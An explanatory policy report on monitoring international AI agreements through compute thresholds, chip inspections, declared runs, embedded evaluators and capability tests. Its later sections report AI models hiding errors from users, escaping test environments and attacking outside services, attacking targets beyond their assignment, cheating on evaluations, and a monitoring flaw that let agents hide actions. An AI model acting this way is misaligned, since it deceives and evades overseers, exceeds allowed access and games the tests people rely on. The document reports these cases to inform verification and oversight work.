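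**Distillation**, or training on a stronger model's answers, gave a gain of about 10 in Davidson and colleagues' review, using about 2.5 percent of the original training compute. It can also turn a gain that requires extra compute at every use into a lasting one, but only partly. The experiments in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tried to build the benefit of scaffolding into a model's weights. Students the same size as their teachers still performed worse, while larger students narrowed or closed the gap.

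**Tools and scaffolding** are the programs around a model that let it search, run code, keep notes or check its work. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolding for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and the best version greatly improved its results on 3,900 test items. Scaffolding that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself raised its accuracy by only 0.17. Progress in the strongest models can therefore improve the performance of weaker models trained long before.

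The early signals register some of these methods much better than others.

| Method | Where the extra compute goes | Signal that still registers it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | A further run on existing chips | Activity logs, if the developer shares them |
| Longer reasoning | Every use | Total chips and power |
| Many attempts with selection | Every use, times the number of attempts | Total chips and power |
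| Parallel agents | Every use, times the number of agents | Total chips and power |
| Distillation | A small run, plus the stronger model's answers | The stronger model's original run |
| Tools and scaffolding | Very little in some cases | Often none |

### What training thresholds leave out

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for converting inference-time compute into training compute. It counts in factors of ten:

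effective factors of ten = factors of ten in training + 0.7 × factors of ten in inference

By this rule, a model given 100 times more compute for inference performs as if its training had used about 25 times the compute (0.7 × 2 = 1.4 factors of ten). The 0.7 comes from earlier research, which found that using ten times more inference often improved performance as much as using three to ten times more training compute.

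No single conversion factor will suit every task or stay accurate for long. Budget size made a large difference on some tasks in AISI's tests and almost none on software repair. Ord acknowledges that many methods reach a plateau where extra inference stops helping, but he expects developers to keep raising that plateau. AISI's cyber tests support this expectation, since models released from November 2025 made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow. An estimate based on how well last year's models used extra compute will therefore probably be too low for this year's models.

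Ord sees no easy way to repair training thresholds. Counting inference toward them would be awkward, because the result would depend on how each user ran the model and not only on the model. He suggests a lower training threshold for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy inference, but notes that this would make the rule more complicated and less clear-cut.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU AI Act, the rescinded US order and Britain's voluntary code, and found that none attaches any duty to inference. He cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe several ways in which a model's training compute can understate its capability. Ansari singles out inference because it needs no further training.

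He also rated 20 ways to monitor or control the use of models. Companies already sell or run the underlying technology for 15 of them, for example to keep records of customers' requests. But he judged none adequate against a technically advanced state that runs the models itself, which is the main concern for an international agreement.

### Testing installed capacity as an indicator

The main reply to Ord is that inference also needs chips and power. A state needs enough computers to run a model for longer or in more copies, and monitors can estimate how many it has. Ord himself points out that if each use takes 100 times the compute, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks.

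A worked example shows how far this reply holds. Take the fleet of 33,000 H100s from the earlier example, which could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days. Suppose the run produces a model with 300 billion parameters. Using a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes, so each token costs 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations. Chips usually achieve a smaller share of their full speed when serving a model than when training one, so assume 10 percent. The fleet can then produce:

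33,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.10 ÷ (6 × 10<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 5.5 million tokens a second

If one copy of the model works at 50 tokens a second, the fleet can run about 110,000 copies at once. All of them could start soon after training ends, because the chips used for training become free. The true number could easily be several times higher or lower, since the speed of a copy and the efficiency of the chips are assumptions.

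| Use of the fleet | Result | With twice as many chips |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 100 days | 50 days |
| Run the model normally | 110,000 copies | 220,000 copies |
| Run it with 100 times the inference per task | 1,100 copies | 2,200 copies |
| Train a model as capable as the heavily run one | Nearly 7 years | About 3.5 years |

The first three rows support the reply to Ord. The number of chips limits both training and use, so a monitor who knows the size of a fleet knows roughly the most its owner could do with either, however the owner divides the chips. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that developers use about four times as much compute for inference as for training. If so, developers normally use only about a fifth of their chips for training, and could train about five times faster by moving the rest over.

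The last row is a problem for the reply. By Ord's rule, the heavily run copies perform like a model trained with 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which this fleet would need nearly seven years to train. A monitor who judged the state only by the training run the state could finish in a few months would miss what 1,100 copies can already do. Installed capacity therefore limits how much work a state can do at its best performance level, but is a much weaker guide to how high that level is.

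The size of the fleet is highly informative if governments fear that a rival will run enough copies to do the work of a large research workforce, but almost useless if they fear a single successful cyberattack. Under the same assumptions, 100 chips, few enough to fit in a shipping container, could process the 50 million tokens of one of AISI's longest runs in about 50 minutes. An average run cost AISI only about $10, so the true requirement is probably smaller.

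Heavy inference also means that monitors should count the total capacity across all of a state's sites rather than the largest data center, because an owner can split inference among many locations. The rescinded US order is a partial precedent. It required cloud companies to report clusters that exceeded 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s, and had very fast connections between machines, according to Ansari's paper on hardware. The condition about connections made sense for finding clusters suited to training, but a rule meant to cover inference would have to drop it.

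### Three indicators to add to training compute

Monitors can add three measures to their estimate of the training run: total installed capacity, reinforcement-learning compute and the scale of deployment.

| Indicator | Main source | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Total installed capacity | Satellite images, chip sales, power records | A year or more for a large new site; none for chips already running |
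| Reinforcement-learning compute | Developer's activity logs | Days or weeks from the start of the run |
| Deployment scale | Cloud companies' billing and usage records | None before the model is complete |

**Total installed capacity** gives the most warning time, and monitors can estimate it without the owner's consent. They can set the alarm level at the smallest fleet that could finish a forbidden run before other states could respond. For a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, that is about 18,000 H100s, assuming a six-month response instead of the 100 days used in the earlier calculation. A state with 10,000 chips would have to acquire 8,000 more to reach that level, and monitors could notice during the months of purchase and construction.

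Post-training gains lower the alarm level. If a tenfold gain from reasoning meant that a tenth of the training compute was enough, the developer would need only 1,800 chips, a fleet too small for satellites to find reliably and too common to be suspicious. Epoch AI's estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year already includes the later stages of training, so multiplying by another ten for reinforcement learning would count the same gain twice. Multiplying the gains from several enhancements is also unsafe, because Davidson and colleagues could not establish their combined effect.

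**Reinforcement-learning compute** is more informative about a particular model, but it comes late. By the subtraction used earlier for short runs, an eight-day run and a six-month response time would require almost six months' notice from the developer. That is hard to ask for training that developers repeat often. A more workable rule would have developers keep a running total of compute for each model, including the original run and all later training, and report before the total passes an agreed level. Inspectors could then see a model approaching the limit over several smaller runs, though only at developers that declare them.

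**Deployment scale** means the number of copies in use and the tokens they produce. Ansari rates billing records as a source that monitors could use today, but each company's records cover only its own customers, and a state that runs its own data centers may have no such records to share. Even complete records would come too late to prevent the model from being built, but they could warn of a rapid expansion in its use if the owner had to buy or rent more chips. An owner with idle chips could go from a few test copies to 110,000 within days, with no advance sign except the chips themselves.

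## Declared training runs and monitoring while a run is under way

When a developer already has its chips running, satellites and sales records give no warning of a forbidden run, and tests of the finished model come too late. An agreement can narrow this gap by requiring developers to declare large runs in advance and let inspectors check their records as training proceeds and test saved copies of the model at set points. Officials would then decide whether training could continue.

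The table applies these steps to the earlier example, in which the run takes four months and other states need six months to respond fully. It assumes that the developer gives the minimum two months' notice and spends the last month on reinforcement learning.

| Step | Lead time | What other states learn |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 6 months | Planned size, place and date |
| Start of the run | 4 months | Whether the declared chips are doing the declared work |
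| Test of a copy saved halfway | 2 months | The loss so far and the first skills |
| Test at the end of the main run | 1 month | Skills before reinforcement learning |
| Tests during reinforcement learning | Under 1 month | Most of what the finished model can do |

Only the notice comes early enough for a six-month response. The later checks are still useful because an agreement can require training to stop at each one until officials approve the next stage. A cooperative developer can then halt within days, and governments need the full six months only if it refuses. A refusal would also be evidence, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat non-cooperation as itself a violation.

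### How much notice the rules require

The EU AI Act gives developers two weeks to notify the European Commission after a model meets the compute threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Developers plan large runs well ahead, so a candid developer would notify the Commission before training begins. But outsiders can't easily establish when a developer knew that its model would meet the threshold.

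The earlier run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days uses 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP a day and crosses the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> on day 10. A developer that claimed to have learned the size of its run only then could wait until day 24 to give notice, with 76 days of training left. The Act also lets training continue afterward.

The 2023 US order covered planned runs as well as current ones. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to implement it through quarterly reports on runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP that a company planned to start within six months. The proposal lapsed with the order, before the department finalized the rule. Under the proposal, a run planned well ahead would have appeared in a report three to six months before it started. For a 100-day run, that would have left at least about 190 days between the report and the end of the run, just enough for a six-month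 response. For a one-month run, it could have left as little as four months, which is too short.

Other laws impose their duties at a later stage. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires developers to publish a report on a new model when they deploy it. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public and exclude research and development that a company keeps in-house. A Chinese developer can therefore train a large model without declaring the run under those measures, though the government may learn of it in other ways.

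| Rule | Status | When the developer must report | Shortest lead time for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that the model will | 76 days |
| Commerce Department proposal | Never took effect | Every quarter, for runs planned within six months | About 190 days, if planned ahead |
| Licenses (Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre) | Proposed | Before the run, by applying | The run plus the review |
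| California law | In force | When it deploys the model | None |
| China's interim measures | In force | When it offers a public service | None |

A license requirement gives the firmest notice because the developer may not begin a run until officials have answered. Officials can take longer over an unusual application without losing any time to respond, whereas a review that starts when a developer gives notice uses up some of that time. The drawback is that lawful developers would have to wait.

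### Checking a declaration against the chips

How far a declaration can be trusted depends on how well it can be checked. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out an early and detailed scheme for doing this (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model). First, software built into the chip freezes it at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights held in its memory. The timing is random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in false weights. The owner keeps the copy, and the chip records only a hash, a short code computed from the copy that in practice no other data would match.

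The developer must also keep a transcript of each run, with its training data, settings and intermediate copies of the model. For every hash, inspectors ask for the transcript of the run that produced those weights. Training is nearly deterministic, so a developer would find it very hard to fake a transcript that leads to the same weights. Inspectors can use a true transcript to find the run's total compute, its share of reinforcement learning, and whether its data included code for cyberattacks.

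Finally, inspectors need to know which chips the developer owns so that they can choose some at random. They check each chosen chip's serial number and stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. The owner can send the chips to a neutral site if it does not want inspectors in its data center.

Inspectors need only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. Let *q* be the probability that a randomly chosen chip took part and saved a snapshot. The probability that *s* inspected chips all miss the run is (1 − q)<sup>s</sup>, so catching it with probability *p* requires:

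s ≥ ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)

Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and secretly uses some of them for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. At full speed the run takes about 116,000 chip-days, or 3,900 chips for 30 days, which is 3.9 percent of the fleet. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 percent of those chips will save at least one during the run, so q, the share of the fleet holding a snapshot from the run, is about 3.7 percent. Inspectors must examine 62 chips a month to have a 90 percent chance of catching the run. Shavit's table shows how quickly the number of chips to examine grows for smaller runs.

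| Size of the run | Inspections a year for a fleet of 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 60 |
| 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 771 |
| 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 2,980 |
| 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 24,300 |

The number of inspections needed is inversely proportional to the size of the training run. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a dangerous model tenfold in a year, inspectors would need ten times as many samples to give the same assurance.

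These figures are for catching a run within 30 days of its end, which is too late to stop it. They also apply only to runs at least twice the size of the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit is not evidence of a violation. Shavit proposes solving both problems by inspecting continuously and setting the detection target at a fraction of the limit. If the limit is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the target is 10<sup>25</sup>, the 100-day run reaches twice the target on day 20, and inspectors would probably find a snapshot by about day 50. That would leave 50 days to stop the run, but it would require roughly ten times as many inspections. An agreement that also required notice of every run above 10<sup>25</sup> could treat the undeclared run as a violation at that point.

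Shavit estimated that detecting a training run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP anywhere in the world would take some 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate assumed a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world has somewhat less computing power than that today, so the estimate is not yet outdated.

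The technical assumptions are harder to meet. Many chips already sold lack the security features the scheme needs, and an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat those features, so inspectors must look for damage. The chip's software also can't reliably tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling. Until it can, Shavit would exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only those the owner agreed to have monitored. Inspectors also can't check a run's transcript by repeating the whole run, because that would take as much computing as the original. They would have to repeat parts of it, without seeing the developer's data and weights.

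### Which methods are ready

Because any single method has weaknesses, Baker and colleagues combine six, which they call layers. Each layer could verify compliance on its own if it were fully developed.

| Layer | How it checks a declaration | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log traces of their activity | Some features are common; verification needs more research, and some chips may need replacing |
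| Network taps | Devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Some versions could fit existing chips, after development |
| Analog sensors | Power readings show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Could fit existing chips, after development |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Ready |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Largely ready |
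| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence without consent | In use for other agreements |

The three layers that states could use soon all depend on people. Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. Violations would be hard to detect this way in a state project with a small, carefully chosen staff, and as developers use AI for more of the work, fewer people will need to know about a run. The three technical layers could provide firmer evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to be able to get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

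Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras. One type of secure add-on processor could compare a chip's memory with the declared work. They estimate that engineers could design and test it in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Another proposal would limit what chips can do without inspecting the computation. A group of, say, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry the text a model produces for users, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange in a big training run. Engineers could probably build this with minor changes to existing equipment. An agreement could then allow such groups to run models without declaring each job, and send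 inspectors only to halls where all the chips have fast connections to one another.

Baker and colleagues limit their scope to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. A short reinforcement-learning run like DeepSeek's, which 500 chips could finish in just over a week, may fall outside that scope.

### What a half-trained model reveals

Inspectors who have confirmed the size of a run still need to know what it will produce. The loss is the easiest thing to forecast. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code at the start of training, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The scaling law also makes a surprising change in loss unlikely late in a run, since the second half of the training data lowers the loss only a little.

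Shavit warned in 2023 that extrapolations from scaling laws could not yet reliably predict what a model would be able to do. Testing a copy saved during the run gives a partial answer. If a half-trained copy can already carry out a dangerous task, the finished model very probably can too. If the copy fails, inspectors learn much less, because the skill may appear later in the run or after it.

A test that the model fails is even less reassuring if reinforcement learning will follow. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning used so little compute that a test at the end of the main run would have come after about 96 percent of the total had been used. A check scheduled by total FLOP could therefore fall near the end of training and still come before much of the gain in capability.

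Forecasts of performance in reinforcement learning have improved. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the 2025 paper that reported DeepSeek's figures, found that performance during such training rises and then levels off in an S-shaped curve. The researchers fitted the curve to smaller amounts of compute and used it to predict the results of a run of up to 100,000 GPU-hours. The prediction was for tasks like those in training, so an inspector could not use it to judge whether a model trained on mathematics will also get better at attacking computer networks.

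A model's behavior can also change during a run in ways that a forecast of the loss would not show. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, cites joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favored what a grader would reward over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progressed. OpenAI also found that its model GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave notes advising its successors to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

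Inspectors should therefore schedule more checks during reinforcement learning than during the main run, and space them by the compute spent on that stage. To estimate capabilities earlier, they could also ask the developer to give a saved copy a short course of reinforcement learning in the middle of the main run, which would take little compute compared with the run itself. This test would probably still understate the final model's capabilities, because the final model's reinforcement learning starts from better weights.

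### The pauses of 2026

The last step, a decision to stop, was partly tested in 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold for longer. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that the company wanted to use smaller runs first to test its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", meaning evidence that a model does what its developers intend.

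In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, which OpenAI then fixed. It resumed reinforcement learning on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

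Both episodes support checking models during a run. A developer can stop reinforcement learning quickly, hold back a large run until smaller ones yield more evidence, and restart without abandoning the project. In both cases, the trigger was a model's behavior during testing or training, months before any release test would have been due. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same point about the July attack, saying that tests of the final version could not have caught it.

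The pauses were an easy test of an agreement, though, because OpenAI chose when to stop, set its own conditions for restarting and judged for itself that it had met them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the company's announcement to October 23, more than three weeks after training restarted. A treaty body that relied on public statements would have learned of the restart long after an 11-day pause had ended, and would have had to trust OpenAI's word that training had stopped at all.

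Companies have a strong incentive to keep pauses short. OpenAI said in August that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that accepts such costs and delays alone risks falling behind rivals that do not pause. An agreement that imposed the same checks on everyone would weaken that incentive.

### Evaluators inside the developer

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like that of employees. These evaluators would see a run as it happened and could report on it independently, so they could supply what the pauses lacked.

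Anthropic was the first to begin, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started to give this access to a team from METR, the organization behind the time-horizon measurements. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the six members received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or some details of model architecture. METR may publish without Anthropic's approval. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

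OpenAI had held a smaller trial over the summer. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. They found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. The trial ended on August 11, but the public summary came out only on October 22, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had repaired the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

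On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research. The first part of METR's work comes closest to monitoring a declared run. According to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, using samples of its saved copies, training and test records, and monitor alerts. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor training runs, though mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

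| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Two people, three weeks | Code, documents and some staff, with an escort | Broad summary; they could not reveal what OpenAI redacted |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October | Close to that of an employee | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may discuss |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Chosen models, saved copies, training results and approved staff | Two reports; Apollo may explain the effect of redactions |
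| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Alignment tests and their results | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |

By late November the work at Anthropic was under way, and OpenAI had signed agreements that fell short of its pledge. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organizations seem free to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by thezvi, recalls outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access well after the pledge.

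The number of outside researchers also limits monitoring. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six researchers will spend most of their time keeping up with a large developer's output. The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack supports his argument. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three outside researchers had six days on site in total and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work often missed key details or was wrong.

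An agreement would also need evaluators to check whether a run stayed below a compute limit and whether the company has declared all its runs. The teams at OpenAI are instead examining how models behave and whether safeguards work. Under the terms thezvi reviewed, none of the four teams is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* suggests a way to organize a broader check. Several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to private information about their monitoring and pace of progress. METR planned to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a company was about to release anything. A treaty body could make similar periodic visits in addition to checking individual runs, so that a developer could not avoid scrutiny by splitting its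 work into runs too small to declare. But the companies approved which private information METR could disclose, and a treaty body could not let a developer decide whether evidence of a violation is disclosed.

### What a declaration leaves out

AI companies worry that embedded evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors, even though the American companies chose their evaluators and the evaluators do not work for a rival government. Anthropic considers information about compute and training too sensitive to publish, but a treaty declaration would have to include it. States would be even more reluctant to share such information with inspectors from a rival state.

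Shavit's hashes are meant to ease this conflict, because inspectors can hold a hash without being able to read the weights behind it. They don't remove it, because checking a transcript still requires rerunning parts of the work on computers that both sides trust not to leak, and Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". Simpler rules expose less information. Counting chips at a declared site, for example, reveals the site's capacity but nothing about the model.

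Access also gives no protection against work the developer has not declared. A state can report an ordinary run at one site while using undeclared chips elsewhere, and finding those chips then depends on satellites, sales records and intelligence. At known sites, inspectors can limit what remains hidden by accounting for the chips' time. A fleet of 100,000 H100s has 10 million chip-days in 100 days. On the earlier assumptions, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs 3.3 million of them, so inspectors can rule that run out if they can verify how more than two-thirds of the fleet's time was used. For a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, they would have to verify almost 97 percent, and idle chips and small errors in the records could easily exceed the remaining 3 percent.

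## Confirming with capability tests, and how late they come

Accounting for chip time can show which models a developer could have trained, but finding out what a model can do requires testing it. Such tests provide the most direct evidence available under an agreement. But in 2026 the results became public weeks or months after the developer had the model, and in one case a tester's results for a single model differed by a factor of more than twenty.

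### How testers establish a capability

In the simplest method, testers start from a harm, such as a cyberattack, choose tasks that an attacker would have to complete, set a pass mark and give the model the tasks. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards the model needs. OpenAI's rulebook for these decisions, the Preparedness Framework, has levels called High and Critical. But a rating does not always mean that a model passed a test. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated that model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. Readers of such a rating need to know whether the company has seen the ability or has only failed to rule it out.

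Time horizons avoid a single pass mark by measuring how success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to work as fast as they can, and averages their successful times to get the task's length. The model then attempts every task six times, about 1,000 runs in all, and analysts fit a curve to the results:

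p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, and b describes how sharply success drops as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds at 80 percent of three-hour tasks and 20 percent of 48-hour tasks.

The curve averages over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't prove that a model can do a particular two-hour task.

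Some doublings of the horizon are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 METR tasks. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so a model can go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A trend line that starts with models in the lower range may exaggerate how fast ability grew.

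In simulated network attacks, testers build a private computer network with planted weaknesses and tell the model to reach a protected machine. They count how many steps it completes and how often it reaches the goal. A complete attack is strong evidence of skill because every step has to work, but a network with no defenders is easier to break into than a real one. AISI's simulated attacks with larger token budgets were tests of this kind.

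Expert trials measure what people achieve with a model's help. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight working hours to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others had achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes it unlikely that Fable 5 went to the better researchers. But the trial compares two models on one task, so it does not show how much either helps compared with working without AI.

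### Why a failure proves less than a pass

A model that breaks into a simulated network without cheating can break into that network, but if it fails, testers know only that it failed with the prompts, tools, budget and number of attempts they gave it. A test result is therefore a lower bound on what someone else could get out of the model.

If a model has a 5 percent chance of completing an attack on each attempt, it has a 74 percent chance (0.95<sup>6</sup>) of failing all six times in six attempts, the number METR uses per task. The testers would then probably record that the model can't do it. An attacker who let the model try 100 times would have a more than 99 percent chance of succeeding. Testers would need 59 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success, according to the same formula that gave the number of chips to inspect.

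Better prompts and tools can raise the 5 percent itself. METR first uses a small set of practice tasks to choose the software around the model and fix avoidable failures. It also checks whether the model had enough tokens. A developer with months of experience and a larger budget may still do better. AISI found that models solved some cyber tasks only with budgets much larger than usual.

Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how the organization looked for deliberate underperformance in GPT-5. AI tools reviewed the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about what could have made the results misleading. Both steps depended on OpenAI's help. A state under suspicion would have a reason to give false answers, so inspectors would have to verify them.

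Passing a test can exaggerate a model's usefulness in another way. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas real work often depends on background knowledge and has no clear right answer. METR reports that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

Two reports from November 2026 show how large the gap between test results and performance on real work can be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46 percent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. That puts the 50 percent horizon on OpenAI's own work at roughly two to four hours, whereas METR's corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February, is about 12 hours. The tasks and the models differ, so the comparison is rough. Success rates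 also varied widely by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models actual work from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

Whether this gap matters depends on the danger. A government that fears automated research should care about the real-work figures. One that fears a cyberattack should give more weight to the best result anyone has achieved, because an attacker needs only one success.

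### How late the evidence came in 2026

METR's 1,000 runs should take about a day, but METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. The software that runs the tasks breaks down, and people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated. METR also publishes a time horizon only after the model is public. It tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added the result to its page on May 8, five to ten weeks later.

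Some models never get a figure, and in early September METR's page still had none for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. The testing workload is not getting lighter, since TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists seven models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released within ten days that month.

The first public warning about GPT-6 Astra came from its developer, OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating for cybersecurity on September 1 and began giving selected organizations access on September 3.

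AISI had tested a pre-release version, but its independent report appeared only on September 28, which was 52 days after OpenAI's first warning and 25 days after the rollout began. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the institute switched off OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber requests and ran the model in a simulation. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on, without being asked to.

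Those 52 days matter less to an agreement than the fact that OpenAI already had the model on August 7. If the agreement aims to prevent a state from completing such a model, even a prompt and honest warning from a company can come too late.

A second deadline arrives when another developer releases an open model of similar ability, after which governments can no longer restrict access by putting pressure on one company. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. The dates in the last column of the table are estimates, calculated by adding Epoch AI's four months to the release date.

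| Model | First evidence | First independent result in public | Release | Comparable open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 5: OpenAI's precautionary High rating | February 20: METR's time horizon | February 5 | June 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March: METR's tests | May 8: METR's time horizon | Before May 8 | By September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 7: OpenAI's statement | September 28: AISI's report | From September 3 | January 2027 |
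| Anthropic's internal "Model 2" | July: end of training | November 5: METR's report | None by November 5 | Unknown |

Based on AISI's range, an open model would match Astra's cyber skills between January and April 2027. Other states that began a six-month response on the day of the institute's report would finish in late March, which could be almost three months after such a model appeared. If they had started on August 7, they would finish in early February, which would still be too late if the model appeared in January.

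Both lags come from years when developers could freely release open models. An agreement restricting such releases might lengthen the lags, but only if it covered the developers who usually catch up first.

An open model is also the easiest to check, because testers don't need the developer's permission, can remove its safeguards and can repeat one another's work. Capabilities are therefore easiest to confirm after a model has been openly released and can no longer be withdrawn.

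### When one model gets several scores

Late evidence can be inaccurate too. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting a flaw in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests its answer would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

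| How METR treats cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
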